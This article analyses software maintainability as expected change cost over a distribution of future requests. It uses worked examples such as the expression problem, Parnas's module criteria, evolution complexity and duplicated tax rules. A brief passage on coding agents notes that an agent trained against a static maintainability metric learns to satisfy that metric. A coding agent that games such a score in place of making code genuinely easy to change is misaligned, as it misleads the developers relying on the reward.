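# Software maintainability and the unknown distribution of future change requests

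## What maintainability means and how it is measured

Software maintainability is how easily people can change an existing program. Programmers call code maintainable when they can fix or extend it quickly and without breaking something else. Engineers have defined maintainability and tried to measure it since the 1970s. Their definitions all refer to modification, but they are much vaguer about which modifications count.

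### Change requests and their cost

Maintenance work arrives as change requests, which are demands to alter the behaviour or structure of existing code. For example, a customer reports that an invoice rounds the tax wrongly, or a shop wants its website to take a second currency. Somebody decides whether the change is worth the money. If it is, a programmer reads enough of the code to see where the change belongs, makes the edit, which is often a small part of the work, and tests both the old behaviour and the new.

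Textbooks sort these requests into four kinds. Corrective maintenance repairs faults. Adaptive maintenance keeps a program working when its environment changes, such as when a new operating system comes out. Perfective maintenance adds features or improves existing ones, and preventive maintenance prevents later problems, often by tidying the code so that future changes take less work. SWEBOK's *Software Maintenance*, a chapter in a guide to what software engineers should know, lists the first three as the original set and traces the preventive kind to a later standard, IEEE 14764.

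The usual figures for how maintenance work divides are old. George Mason University's *Overview of Software Maintenance and Evolution* gives a split of 50% perfective, 25% adaptive, 21% corrective and 4% preventive, but warns that the numbers rest on studies from the early 1980s and probably no longer hold. James Madison University's *The Maintenance of Software Products* puts adaptive and perfective work together at 75%, the same total, so both may go back to the same surveys. The same change can also get different labels depending on what the maintainer intended, according to a technical report by Kazman and colleagues quoted by arc42, a project that publishes templates and advice for software architects. Even with a reliable split, a programmer would know only that half the coming work is enhancement, not which enhancements will be requested.

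Most spending on a long-lived system comes after delivery. McCall, Richards and Walters (1977), in *Factors in Software Quality*, a General Electric study for the US Air Force, cited analyses in which maintenance and redesign cost more than the initial development, and fixing an error in a running system cost up to 30 times as much as fixing it during system testing. This is partly because development ends while use can go on for decades, and partly because use brings new requests. Laszlo Belady and Meir Lehman, in *A model of large program development* (1976), proposed a law of continuing change, under which a system in use keeps changing until its owners judge it cheaper to freeze it and build it again. Code does not wear out as hardware does, so the pressure to change it has to come from new machines and new requests.

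In *How to effectively define and measure maintainability*, Pizka and Deißenböck describe a 15-year-old telecommunications system with 3.5 million lines of code, on which 50 to 100 developers completed 150 change requests a year. If those developers did nothing else, each request took four to eight person-months on average.

### The standard definitions

McCall's team reduced about 55 terms from the literature to eleven "quality factors", with maintainability and flexibility as separate factors. IEEE (1990), the engineers' professional body, gave a broader definition of maintainability in its glossary of software terms. The international standard ISO 9126 also defined it, and Squoring, a maker of software-measurement tools, reproduces that definition in a glossary. ISO/IEC 25010 succeeded ISO 9126, and India adopted the current edition, from 2023, unaltered as the Bureau of Indian Standards'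 *Systems and Software Engineering* (2024).

| Source and term | What the term means | Changes it covers |
|---|---|---|
| McCall and colleagues, "maintainability" | Effort to locate and fix an error in an operational program | Error fixes |
| McCall and colleagues, "flexibility" | Effort to modify an operational program | Any modification |
| IEEE, "maintainability" | Ease of modifying a system or component | Correcting faults, improving performance or other attributes, adapting to a changed environment |
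| ISO 9126 (in Squoring), "maintainability" | Capability of the product "to be modified" | Modification in general |
| ISO/IEC 25010 (in Bureau of Indian Standards), "maintainability" | Capability "to be modified by the intended maintainers with effectiveness and efficiency" | Corrections, improvements, adaptation to changes in environment, requirements and functional specifications |

The oldest entry is in one respect the most careful, because McCall's team separated error fixes from other modifications and so allowed for a program that is easy to fix but hard to modify in other ways, or the reverse. They also told Air Force managers to choose among the factors based on what they expected to happen. A long expected life called for maintainability, an experimental system whose specification would keep changing called for flexibility, and rapid progress in hardware called for portability.

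Later definitions of maintainability cover more kinds of change. The 1990 IEEE definition does not explicitly mention new features, which are a large part of maintenance work according to the textbook figures. A later definition in the joint ISO, IEC and IEEE vocabulary, also in Squoring's glossary, adds the phrase "change or add capabilities". A program that is easy to repair but hard to extend would look less maintainable under the later definition, even if its code had not changed. ISO/IEC 25010 treats "flexibility" as a separate characteristic, now defined as the capability to adapt to changes in requirements, contexts of use or system environment. Adaptation to changed requirements therefore falls under both maintainability and flexibility.

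ISO 9126 defines "changeability" as the capability to enable "a specified modification". *A Survey on Large Language Model Impact on Software Evolvability and Maintainability* (Matias, Freire and colleagues, 2026) gives that definition alongside one for "evolvability", a system's capacity to take on substantial change over the long run. The two are identical except for the words "product" and "system", and both leave the modification for someone else to specify.

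None of the definitions contains weights for different kinds of modification either. Suppose one program takes an hour to repair and a month to extend, and another takes a day to repair and a week to extend. The definitions in the table don't determine which is more maintainable. ISO/IEC 25010 refers to "intended maintainers" but not to intended modifications.

### Two ways of measuring

One way of measuring looks only at the code. A static metric is a number computed from the text of a program without making any change to it. The best known is cyclomatic complexity, which Thomas McCabe introduced in 1976. It counts the independent paths through a routine, and for ordinary code that comes to the number of decision points plus one. Here is a function that prices a parcel:

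```
def fee(weight, express):
    if weight > 20:
        return 12
    if express:
        return 9
    return 5
```

It has two decisions, so its cyclomatic complexity is 3.

The Maintainability Index combines that count with two measures of size. In its common three-term form it is

MI = 171 − 5.2 ln(V) − 0.23 G − 16.2 ln(L)

where G is the cyclomatic complexity, L the number of lines, and V the "Halstead volume", the number of symbols in the code multiplied by the base-2 logarithm of the number of different symbols. For a whole system, all three are averages over its modules. Leaving out punctuation, the parcel function has 16 symbols, 11 of them different, which makes V about 55. With G = 3 and L = 6 the index comes to roughly 120. By the usual convention anything above 85 is easy to maintain.

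Raising the price of a heavy parcel from 12 to 13 means editing one number, while pricing by distance means adding an argument to the function and finding every place that calls it. The index is 120 for both requests because the formula doesn't include anything about the change requested.

A tool can apply static metrics to millions of lines of code overnight, but how well they predict the cost of real changes is an empirical question. One version of the index has a fourth term for the share of lines that are comments, but Land points out in *Software Deterioration And Maintainability* that the comments may be out of date or wrong. Pizka and Deißenböck add that a tool cannot judge whether a programmer chose a suitable data structure. In a 2003 study of German software organisations, they found that 60% of 47 respondents would call maintenance a significant problem, while only 20% checked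 for maintainability in quality assurance. The criteria used by that 20% varied widely, from cyclomatic complexity to whether the system had a service-oriented architecture.

The other way to measure maintainability is to have maintainers make changes and record how much effort the changes take. Hours are the natural unit, but researchers often don't have that data and use proxies instead. Land mentions one project that counted the modules a change touched and a successor project that counted the programmers working each month.

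The draft of a companion standard on measurement, ISO/IEC's *Systems and software engineering* (2026), includes both approaches. One of its measures is the share of modules whose cyclomatic complexity is under a threshold that each project or organisation sets. Another, "modification efficiency", compares the actual time for each modification with the expected time for its type, and a value below 1 means the work took less time than expected. The expected times may come from past records or industry averages. The draft leaves its users to decide which types of modification to list.

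That freedom can change the verdict even when the code, the team and the recorded hours stay the same. Suppose a team expects three bug fixes to take two hours each and finishes each in one, then expects a new feature to take ten hours and needs twenty. The ratio of actual to expected time is 0.5 for each fix and 2 for the feature. The average is 0.875 over the four requests but 1.25 over the two types of request, so whether the result falls below or above 1 depends on how much a feature counts relative to a fix.

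For people who have to write maintainability into a contract, arc42 advises first asking which types of change they expect, then setting limits on the effort for representative ones. One of its sample requirements is that adding a new entity type should take no more than five days and touch at most three modules. A tester can check this requirement, but it covers only one type of change.

### An activity taken for a property

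Pizka and Deißenböck think the word "maintainability" is misleading because its suffix, "-ility", presents the activity of maintaining as a property of the system. The cost of that activity also depends on how good the maintainers are, what tools they have and what people in their organisation still know about the code. Readability is their clearest example, because reading is first of all a skill of the reader.

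They conclude that maintainability has three dimensions: the organisation's skills, the system's technical properties, and the requirements, meaning how much flexibility someone wants, where in the system, and for what purpose. To illustrate the third, they say that the shortest possible program, with no provision for change, may be cheaper to maintain than a flexible design, even if a big change one day forces a rewrite, because the layers added for flexibility may never be used.

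One proposed alternative to a single score is a table that records which facts about the situation affect which maintenance activities. The activities include impact analysis, coding and testing, and the facts include duplicated code, staff turnover and the state of the stored data. In industrial use, the list of facts grew to at least 250. The aim is to reduce the time and money spent on each change request.

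The grammatical objection is weaker than they suggest. "Soluble" also names a property by way of an activity, and the word works for chemists because they say which solvent they mean. But they are right that "maintainable" leaves out who does the maintaining and what they have to change. Their table deals with the first omission much more fully than the second. It separates kinds of activity, such as coding and testing, which occur in nearly every request, whatever the request is for. Land addresses what has to change more directly, saying that a system is maintainable or not "with respect to certain changes", since one fault may need a few edited lines and another a new architecture.

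### Coding agents and training rewards

For decades, a rough understanding of maintainability was good enough. An experienced reviewer who called a design hard to maintain usually had some likely changes in mind, and colleagues could ask which. The vagueness is a bigger problem with coding agents, which are language models that read, edit and run code over many steps to complete a task. An agent can write the first version of a program and also make later changes. There is still little research on how such models affect maintainability over the long run. Matias and colleagues reviewed 87 papers from 2020 to the end of 2024 and found gains in code comprehension and testing, but also unstable or invented output. These findings came mostly from studies of isolated tasks.

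Developers train coding agents partly by reinforcement learning. The agent attempts a task, a program or another model gives the attempt a numerical reward, and training makes the kinds of attempt that earned high rewards more likely. The simplest reward for code is whether it passes its tests, which covers what the code does now. A developer who also wants the code to be easy to change has to score every attempt for that too, and training will push the agent towards whatever raises the score. The score can come from a static metric, which the agent then learns to satisfy, or from how much work later changes take, which requires someone to choose those changes.

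How maintainable a program is depends on which changes it will later need and who will make them. A program that makes one change easy can make another hard. When nobody knows which changes will come or how likely each one is, there is often no definite answer to which of two programs is more maintainable.

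## Maintainability as a relation between a program and a distribution of changes

Maintainability becomes a definite quantity once someone supplies a program C, a change distribution D and a maintainer A. The change distribution assigns a probability to each change request the program may receive. The maintainer may be a person, a team or a coding agent. Write cost(C, d) for what maintainer A spends to carry out change d correctly. The expected cost of change is the average of that cost over the distribution:

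M(C; D, A) = Σ D(d) × cost(C, d)

The sum runs over every change d that D covers, and a lower M means a more maintainable program. If nine requests in ten take two hours each and the tenth takes thirty, M is 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 30 = 4.8 hours.

The formula also needs a unit for cost, such as hours or files edited, and a time horizon for D, because next month's requests may look nothing like those of the next ten years. That makes five inputs, and a reviewer who calls a program maintainable usually names only the program. The distribution that such a judgement depends on, whether or not anyone has written it down, is its reference distribution.

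### Five shapes and four operations

Programming-language researchers have a standard example of how much the distribution can matter, which they call the expression problem. It is easiest to count in a version with shapes. Suppose a drawing program has five shapes (circle, square and so on) and four operations (area, perimeter, draw, move). Each operation works differently for each shape, so the program needs 20 short pieces of code. The programmer can group them by shape or by operation:

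```
# Program A: one class per shape
class Circle:
    def area(self): return 3.14 * self.r ** 2
    def perimeter(self): return 6.28 * self.r
    ...

# Program B: one function per operation
def area(shape):
    if shape.kind == "circle": return 3.14 * shape.r ** 2
    if shape.kind == "square": return shape.side ** 2
    ...
```

(Program A has nothing to do with the maintainer A in the formula.) In program A a new shape is one new class, but a new operation means adding a method to all five existing classes. In program B a new operation is one new function, but a new shape needs an extra branch in all four existing functions. If cost is the number of places a programmer has to touch, it comes to this:

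| Change | Program A (grouped by shape) | Program B (grouped by operation) |
|---|---|---|
| Add a shape | 1 | 4 |
| Add an operation | 5 | 1 |

Let p be the share of requests that add a shape, and let all the others add an operation. The expected costs are then

program A: 1 × p + 5 × (1 − p) = 5 − 4p

program B: 4 × p + 1 × (1 − p) = 1 + 3p

The two programs require edits in the same number of places on average when p = 4/7, or about 57%. If users ask for three new shapes for every new operation, p is 3/4, and a change means editing an average of 2 places in program A and 3.25 in B. If they ask for three new operations for every new shape, the averages for the same code are 4 for A and 1.75 for B.

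The break-even point also depends on the size of the program. With s shapes and o operations, it is p = (s − 1)/(s + o − 2), so in a program with ten shapes and four operations, grouping by shape is better only if more than three quarters of the requests are for shapes.

The observation is much older than its name. Cook (1990), in *Object-Oriented Programming Versus Abstract Data Types*, credits John Reynolds with arguing in 1975 that the two groupings are complementary, because the strengths of one are generally the weaknesses of the other. Cook's example is a list of integers. It has two "constructors", or ways of making a list (the empty list, and an existing list with a number put in front), and several "observations", such as whether the list is empty and what its first number is. Cook put the constructors along one side of a table and the observations along the other, and pointed out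 that a programmer can group the code by either one.

Cook then added a third way of making a list, an interval such as "all integers from 3 to 9". This required a new case in each of four existing operations in the version organized by observation, but only one new definition and no edits in the version organized by constructor. Adding an observation for the length of a list favored the version organized by observation, though by a smaller margin. In the constructor version, inheritance lets a programmer define new kinds of list that reuse the old definitions and add a length, without editing the old code, but each constructor still needs its own addition.

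*The Expression Problem* (Wadler, 1998), the email that gave the problem its name, describes the cases of a data type as rows and the functions over it as columns. Functional languages make it easy to add columns but fix the rows, while object-oriented languages do the reverse. Wadler challenged language designers to make both easy to add without recompiling existing code or giving up static type checking.

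*Object-oriented software extensions in practice* (Robbes, Róthlisberger and Tanter, 2014) examined more than 130,000 committed changes to projects in Smalltalk, an object-oriented language, and found that programmers added rows and columns equally often. At p = 1/2, the average change to the shapes program touches 3 places if the code is grouped by shape and 2.5 if it is grouped by operation. With this split, which grouping requires fewer edits depends only on whether the program has more shapes or more operations. But an even split across a large collection of projects is weak evidence about any one of them. For a drawing tool whose users keep asking for new shapes, p could be far above 4/7.

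### Rank reversal and dominance

Program A requires less effort than program B for one change and more for another, which is a rank reversal. The ranking also reverses between distributions, since A requires less expected effort than B when the first change has probability p = 3/4 and more when p = 1/4. By contrast, one program dominates another if it requires no more effort for every change considered and less for at least one.

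The choice of distribution can reverse the ranking of two programs only if neither dominates the other. If one dominates, its cost for each change is at most the other's, so its expected cost cannot be higher under any distribution. If neither dominates and their costs differ for some change, each program costs less than the other for at least one change, and a distribution that puts all its weight on that change gives that program the lower expected cost.

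Whether one program dominates another depends on which changes are on the list. Program A dominates B if the list leaves out new operations, but B dominates A if it leaves out new shapes instead.

A reversal can also be real but too small to matter much. Many requests add neither a shape nor an operation. Suppose 80% of all requests correct a single formula, which touches one place in either program, and the rest are split evenly between adding shapes and adding operations. Then the average request touches 1.4 places in program A and 1.3 in program B, and a team could reasonably choose between them on other grounds.

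### Parnas's list of likely changes

Comparing designs one change at a time goes back at least to Parnas's *On the Criteria To Be Used in Decomposing Systems into Modules* (1972). The paper discusses a small indexing program that reads lines of text, forms every "circular shift" of each line by repeatedly moving the first word to the end, and prints all the shifts in alphabetical order. The line "cats chase mice" also appears as "chase mice cats" and "mice cats chase", so a reader can look it up under any of its words.

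Parnas divided this program into modules in two ways. The conventional division follows the flowchart, with one module each for input, shifting, alphabetising and output, and a fifth to run them in order. These modules share tables in memory, so they all depend on how the tables are laid out. In the other division, each module hides one design decision from the rest, a criterion that Parnas called information hiding. For example, one module stores the lines, and the others access the text only by calling its functions, such as one that returns a given character of a given word.

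Both versions could turn into the same running program once assembled, as Parnas pointed out. They would then differ only in the form that people read and change. To compare them, Parnas listed five design decisions that were "likely to change under many circumstances" and worked out which modules each change would reach:

| Decision that changes | Flowchart division | Information-hiding division |
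|---|---|---|
| Format of the input | 1 module | 1 module |
| Keeping all lines in memory at once | Every module | 1 module |
| Packing four characters into each machine word | Every module | 1 module |
| Storing an index of the shifts instead of the shifts themselves | 3 modules | 1 module |
| Sorting the whole list in one go | At least 2 modules | 1 module |

The information-hiding division dominates on this list. It does as well as the other division when the input format changes and better on the other four changes, so we can compare the two without knowing how likely each change is.

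But it does need the list, which Parnas chose and described as partial. The same paper mentions two other possible requests that information hiding seems to handle less well. One is a request for more speed. Parnas warned that the information-hiding version would run much less efficiently if every access to the text were an ordinary procedure call, and proposed a special tool to insert the routines directly into the code. The flowchart version doesn't have this problem, because control rarely passes between its modules.

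The other is to generate the shifts in alphabetical order from the start, so that nothing has to sort them afterwards. The shifting module's published interface specified a different order, so a programmer could not make this change without altering the interface. Parnas called that a design error. In the flowchart version, the shifting module could probably write its table in sorted order, and the alphabetiser would pass the table on unchanged. If so, the flowchart version takes less work for this change, and neither version is better for every change on the longer list.

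Parnas advised starting a design by listing the decisions that are difficult or that are likely to change, and then giving each one a module that hides it. A designer who follows this advice is guessing at the change distribution before writing any code.

### Maintainer, time horizon and unit of cost

So far, the shapes example has varied only the program and the distribution, but the other three inputs can also change the verdict. With p held at one half, program B is ahead, 2.5 places to 3.

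Suppose each place takes one hour in either program. Now suppose a new maintainer, who has only worked with code grouped into classes, needs two hours per place in program B. For this maintainer, B takes 5 hours per change and A still takes 3. Evidence from architecture makes such a difference plausible. In *Measuring Flexibility*, Davis (2013) studied parametric models, which are building designs that a computer recalculates when an architect changes a number or a rule. He noted that the time a modification takes depends heavily on how well the user knows the model and the software.

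A developer's access to the code matters as well as their skill. Cook asked whether a user of the code can add a new constructor to it, or only its author. When code is grouped by operation, adding a constructor means editing every operation, which an outside user often can't do. When it is grouped by constructor, the user can write a new one that works alongside the old. A developer who wants new shapes but may not edit the original source therefore can't add them to program B, so the average of 2.5 places is irrelevant to them.

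The time horizon matters partly because each change alters the program that developers have to modify for the next one. Suppose users request three new shapes and then two new operations. In program A, each shape requires an edit in 1 place. A then has eight classes, so each operation requires edits in 8 places, for a total of 19. In program B, each shape requires 4 edits and each operation requires 1, for a total of 14. After the first four changes, A would have needed fewer edits than B (11 versus 13), because the second operation hadn't been requested yet.

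The order of the requests matters too:

| Order of the same five requests | Program A | Program B |
|---|---|---|
| Three shapes, then two operations | 19 | 14 |
| Two operations, then three shapes | 13 | 20 |

The three new shapes and two new operations form six combinations. These give program A six more places to edit if the shapes are added first, or program B six more if the operations are added first. A distribution over single requests is therefore enough only for judging the next change. To judge a longer series of changes, D has to cover whole sequences of requests, and the effort for each request has to be calculated on the code that the earlier ones produced.

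Davis made the related point that the time a change takes is only part of the effort it causes. A quick change may leave a model more complicated and harder to share, which makes more work for later users. The horizon also determines whether building in flexibility saves effort overall. According to Davis, parametric models often take longer to build than other kinds, but designers often recover the time through faster modifications. M leaves out the effort of writing the original program. A design that takes ten extra hours to write and saves two hours per change recovers the extra time at the fifth change.

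The disagreement can disappear when effort is measured in a different unit. A new operation needs five new formulas, one per shape, whether the programmer spreads them over five classes or writes them all in one function. A new shape needs four. The expected number of formulas is 4p + 5(1 − p), or 5 − p, for both programs, so they tie at every p. The rank reversal came from counting the places to edit. Counting places is sensible if most of the effort goes into finding them all, but less so if a tool can list them. Compilers for some languages do this by reporting every function that has no branch for a new case.

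### Evolution complexity

Amnon Eden and Tom Mens tried to turn comparisons like these into a general measure. In *Evolutionary Complexity*, Eden and Mens (2005) observed that software researchers called some designs more flexible than others but had no objective way to check. They borrowed one from the theory of computation, which compares sorting methods by how the number of steps grows as the list gets longer, rather than by their running time on a particular machine. Eden and Mens proposed to measure how the work of changing a program grows, and called this growth its evolution complexity. The term does not refer to how tangled the code is. Researchers had studied that kind of complexity for decades, but Mens (2016), in *Research trends in structural software complexity*, still found no consensus on how to define it.

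The measure starts from a program that meets its current requirements. When the requirements shift, for instance from "handle five shapes" to "handle six", the maintainer adjusts the program until it meets the new ones. A metric then assigns a number to that adjustment. The simplest metric counts the parts of the program that the maintainer added or altered. The last step is to determine how this number grows with the size of the change. It stays constant for some pairings of design and shift and grows linearly for others.

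In the shapes example, a request for a new operation requires one new behaviour per shape, so the request grows with the program. The number of places to edit grows too in program A, reaching 50 if there are 50 shapes, but stays at one in program B.

Comparing how the time for a change grows with the number of shapes is useful because growth eventually outweighs differences between programmers. Two programmers may differ by a factor of three in how long they take per place, but a time that rises with the number of shapes will eventually exceed one that doesn't, whichever of them does the work. Five shapes may be too few for that to happen, so a difference in skill could still determine which change takes longer.

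In *Software Evolution*, a list of publications, Eden dates the first article on the measure to 2004. The article applied the idea to design patterns, which are reusable solutions to common design problems. The Visitor pattern illustrates this kind of analysis. In an object-oriented program that uses it, each operation has its own class, called a visitor, with one method for each kind of object. Adding an operation therefore requires only one new visitor, however many kinds of object there are, while adding a kind of object requires a new method in every visitor. So the pattern makes an object-oriented program like program B in the effort that changes require, with new operations easier to add and new kinds of object harder.

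Eden and Mens wrote that their measure can pick out the most flexible design policy, and for a given type of change it can. The Visitor pattern has two results, constant for one type of change and linear for the other, and combining them requires weights that the measure doesn't include. In terms of the formula at the start of this section, evolution complexity describes cost(C, d) for one type of change at a time and leaves out D. Its users therefore don't have to guess probabilities, but they get a separate result for each type of change and often no overall ranking of designs.

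Mens and Eden also designed an experiment with programmers, and *Revised Experiment in Evolution Complexity* (2005) gives the instructions. The hypothesis concerns the flexibility of programming styles "towards particular changes". The program simulates a digital clock that can display the hour, the seconds or the date, with a button that switches between them. One group gets an object-oriented version in which each display state is a class, following the State design pattern. The other gets a procedural version in which each button has one routine that branches on the current state.

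Both groups first study the code they have received. Then they add a second button, then three more states for setting the clock, then a third button. They record the time for each task in a diary and include the time they spend on testing. The code sketches in the instructions allow a rough count of the classes and routines each task involves:

| Task | Object-oriented version | Procedural version |
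|---|---|---|
| Add a second button | 4 (the shared interface and three state classes) | 1 (a new routine) |
| Add three states | 3 new classes and at least 1 old one | 3 (the list of states and two button routines) |
| Add a third button | 7 (the shared interface and six state classes) | 1 (a new routine) |

Adding buttons is like adding operations in the shapes example, and it clearly favours the procedural version. Adding the three states should favour the object-oriented version, but on this count it doesn't quite, because the programmer must write three new state classes and also edit at least one old one to make the new states reachable. The procedural programmer can add all three states to each button's routine in a single visit. The result again depends on what is counted. If only edits to existing code count, the object-oriented version needs at least one and the procedural version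 needs three, so the object-oriented version could come out ahead.

Two of the three tasks add a button, so a single total of hours would have favoured the procedural version just because of the choice of tasks. Mens and Eden avoided this by asking for a separate total for each task. Other features of the design make the times harder to interpret. Each group works on only one version, so differences between the people mix with differences between the programs, and the only data collected on this is each subject's rating of their own experience, from −3 to +3. Everyone does the tasks in the same order, so practice could hide some of the increase in time between the second button and the third. In both versions, the third button also needs six behaviours where the second needed three, so even the procedural group should take longer over it, although the count of routines stays at one. The sketch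 given to the procedural group already lists two of the three states they will later have to add.

Eden and Mens later reported that the results agreed with their predictions. For one very small program and a handful of prescribed changes, this agreement supports the view that a style can be flexible towards one change and not another. Measuring how large such differences are in ordinary software would require a much bigger study.

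### What the example proves

Discussions of maintainability often conflate three claims of very different strength. The weakest is that the effort of changing a program depends on the change. Program A alone shows this, since adding a shape means editing one place and adding an operation means editing five. Hardly anyone would dispute this claim, and it is compatible with a single maintainability score, because one program can still take more effort than another for every change.

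Even the ranking of two programs can depend on the change. The shapes example proves this too, if we count the places touched. Program A requires edits in fewer places for a new shape and program B for a new operation, and the order of their averages switches at p = 4/7. No single score computed from the code alone can therefore rank every pair of programs correctly for every distribution, because its ranking of A and B stays the same when p changes.

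The example shows that the ranking of one pair of programs depends on the change, but it doesn't prove the strongest claim, that the ranking of every pair does. Suppose program A′ is the same as program A except that it has a second copy of each class in another file, and the two copies must match. Adding a shape to A′ means editing 2 places, and adding an operation means editing 10. Program A dominates A′, and no value of p makes A′ the better choice for these changes.

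Programs A and B are not the only possible designs. *Solutions to the Expression Problem Using Object Algebras* has code in six languages for a technique that lets programmers add both shapes and operations without editing existing code. Program A needs five edits for a new operation and B needs four for a new shape, so the new design dominates both when measured by edits to existing code. It might not when measured in hours, because its code is harder to follow. Wadler admitted that his own solution, which used a different technique, took him a while to see even after he went looking for it.

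## Whether some code is easier to change whatever the change

Program A is easier to change than its duplicated copy A′ for every mix of new shapes and new operations. Many programmers would say that most differences in code quality are like this one, and that the choice between A and B, where each grouping makes some changes harder, is unusual. Clear names, good tests, small size and low coupling (few connections between the parts of a program) seem to help with nearly every change. If they do, a reviewer can call one program more maintainable than another without predicting which changes will be requested.

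### The case for intrinsic quality

The argument needs four premises:

1. Before changing code, a maintainer has to find the right place and understand what the code there does.
2. This work, together with checking afterwards that nothing else broke, is a large part of the cost of most changes.
3. Clear names, tests, small size and low coupling reduce this work, whichever change someone requests.
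4. They don't add as much to the rest of the job, such as the edit itself, as they save.

If all four premises hold, code with these properties is easier to change than code without them under any distribution of future changes. The first premise has only minor exceptions, such as using a tool to rename a function throughout a codebase. The second fits ordinary experience of maintenance, in which making the edit is often a small part of the work. Most of the disagreement is about the words "whichever change" in the third premise, and about the fourth, which people rarely state.

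The parcel-pricing function makes a good test case. This is the same function with scrambled names and some dead code, meaning code that can never run:

```
def q7(a, b):
    z = a - a
    if z > 3:
        return 40
    if a > 20:
        return 12
    if b:
        return 9
    return 5
```

It returns the same price as the original for every parcel. Raising the price of a heavy parcel still means editing one number, but the programmer first has to work out that `a` is a weight and that the 40 is irrelevant. The programmer has to work out the same things before adding an express rate or pricing by distance.

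Even here, the original doesn't dominate the scrambled version if we count every conceivable request. Somebody could ask for the function to be called `q7`, which takes no work in the scrambled version. For any two different programs, a request to make the text exactly match one of them takes no work for that program but some for the other, so no program dominates another over all conceivable requests. One program can dominate another only if we leave out silly requests like these.

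But the silly requests would have to be very common to matter. Suppose an ordinary change takes one hour in the original and three in the scrambled copy, while a silly one takes one hour in the original and none in the copy. The copy then takes less time on average only if more than two thirds of all requests are silly. In general, if one program saves at least s hours over another on every ordinary change and takes at most l hours longer on every silly one, it takes less time on average as long as silly requests make up less than s/(s + l) of the total. We can call this near-dominance. So even if maintainability depends on future changes, for some pairs of programs it hardly matters what those changes are.

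Static metrics detect only part of the difference between these two functions. Only the dead code affects the Maintainability Index, because replacing each name with a meaningless one leaves the number of lines, decisions, symbols and distinct symbols unchanged.

### Exceptions to the usual virtues

Programmers seldom have to choose between a clean program and a sabotaged one. In more realistic choices, the qualities usually considered good in code don't always make it easier to change, and some exceptions are much bigger than others.

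Of the practices that make code easier to change, clear naming has the smallest drawback. A clear name describes what the code does now, so a function called `domestic_fee` becomes misleading when the company starts shipping abroad, while a vaguer name might have stayed accurate. A renaming tool can usually fix this in a minute.

Tests make it easier to check changes that are meant to leave the tested behaviour alone. When a request alters that behaviour, somebody has to change the tests too. If thirty tests contain the price 12, raising the price to 13 breaks all thirty. Tests that check how the code works internally, for instance that it calls routines in a certain order, also make restructuring harder. Tests would probably still save most teams work overall, but how much depends on what they have to change.

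A program can be short for several reasons. One is that its developers removed dead code, which is almost always good. But a program can also be short because it makes no provision for change, like Pizka and Deißenböck's shortest possible program, or because its developers merged pieces of code that looked alike.

Coupling depends on where the boundaries between parts lie. A change within one part is easy, but a change that crosses a boundary may be harder than it would have been without the boundary. Each of Parnas's modules hid one design decision, but producing the shifts in alphabetical order would still have required changing an interface. Programmers can also reduce coupling by giving each part its own copy of some shared code, though whether code should ever be duplicated is disputed.

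### Two copies of a tax rule

Programmers learn early not to repeat themselves. Suppose a shop charges 20% tax on goods and 20% on delivery. It can keep the rule in one function or in two:

```
# One shared function
def tax(amount): return amount * 0.20

# Two copies
def goods_tax(amount): return amount * 0.20
def delivery_tax(amount): return amount * 0.20
```

If the government raises both rates, the programmer edits one place in the shared version and two in the copies. If it lowers the rate for delivery only, the copies need one edit, but the shared version needs about three steps: writing a second function, redirecting the calls for delivery to it, and checking that the calls for goods still use the old one.

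| Change | One shared function | Two copies |
|---|---|---|
| Common (both rates change together) | 1 | 2 |
| Divergent (one rate changes) | 3 | 1 |

Let c be the share of changes that are common. The expected costs are

shared function: 1 × c + 3 × (1 − c) = 3 − 2c

two copies: 2 × c + 1 × (1 − c) = 1 + c

The shared function and the copies take the same average effort to change when c, the share of changes that are common, is two thirds. If 90% of changes are common, the average effort is 1.2 for the shared function and 1.9 for the copies. If only half are, it is 2 for the shared function and 1.5 for the copies. Which design is easier to change therefore depends on c, even though avoiding duplication is one of the most widely taught rules of programming.

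The numbers leave out the main danger of copies, which is that a programmer changes one and forgets the other. If this happens in one in ten common changes and takes 10 units of effort to repair, a common change to the copies takes 3 units on average instead of 2, and the break-even share falls from two thirds to a half. The risk seems to vary between codebases. *Quantifying the Effect of Code Smells on Maintenance Effort* lists a 2009 study in which inconsistently changed copies had more faults than average code in Java and C# systems, but not in a COBOL system.

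The shared function can take more work than expected because programmers often don't split it when a divergent change arrives. If they did, the shop would spend the 3 only once, since it would then have two functions, just as if it had started with copies. Sandi Metz describes what programmers do instead in *The Wrong Abstraction*. One programmer moves duplicated code into a shared "abstraction". Later a requirement arrives that the abstraction almost fits. A second programmer feels obliged to keep the abstraction, and adds a parameter and a condition that depends on it. More requirements bring more parameters and conditions, until nobody can follow the code. By then it looks as if it took a lot of work, so people are even more reluctant to throw it away.

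Metz advises programmers to "prefer duplication over the wrong abstraction". To undo a wrong abstraction, she recommends copying the shared code back into every place that calls it, deleting whatever each caller doesn't need, and then looking for duplication again. In the tax example, each divergent change that programmers add to the shared function makes the next one harder, so a design that looked good for the next change can be a poor choice over the next ten.

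Metz also says that the abstraction may have been right at first. The original shared code became wrong because the requests turned out to differ between callers, not because of anything in its text. Drapper, another programmer with a blog, objects to using Metz's maxim as a reason to avoid abstractions altogether. Drapper argues that nobody can tell whether an abstraction will still be right in the future, so programmers should use one that fits today and not worry. Nobody can be certain, but a programmer only needs to judge whether c is above or below the break-even point. For example, c is probably high if one law sets both tax rates, but it may be close to zero if two separate laws happen to set the same rate this year.

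There is a little evidence about how often real copies change together. In a 2005 study of two Java projects, which Sjøberg and colleagues also list, 36% of the duplicated code needed consistent changes. If c were 0.36, the copies would be much easier to change, at 1.36 against 2.28. But the 36% is a share of the duplicated code, while c is a share of the changes. The study also covered only copies that programmers had left in place, and they may already have merged many of those that kept changing together.

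### Whether all programs are equal on average

Even if every design is good for some changes and bad for others, it doesn't follow that all programs are equally maintainable on average over all possible changes. An equality of this kind does hold in search and optimisation, for which David Wolpert and William Macready proved the well-known "no free lunch" theorems in the 1990s. One of them states that any two search methods that never try the same point twice do equally well on average over all possible functions on a finite set. If one method does better on some functions, the other does better on others by enough to cancel it out.

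A similar result for programs is possible, but only in an artificial setting. Suppose a program is a text of two characters, each `a` or `b`, and a request names the text that the program should become. The difficulty of a request is the number of characters to change. Whatever the starting text, the four possible requests have difficulties of 0, 1, 1 and 2, so the average is 1 for every program. With longer texts and bigger alphabets, the average is still the same for every program, as long as the length is fixed and every target is equally likely.

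The result depends on a symmetry between programs, in which the possible changes take the same amounts of work in every program, only in a different order. Real software need not have this symmetry. Users request behaviour, and the amount of work depends on how far the existing code is from the nearest version that behaves as requested, and on how long the maintainer takes to understand the existing code. In the shapes example, weighting requests equally gives an average of 3 places for program A, 2.5 for B and 6 for A′. Possible requests also cannot all have equal weight if there are infinitely many of them, and there is no reason to think that users choose requests at random.

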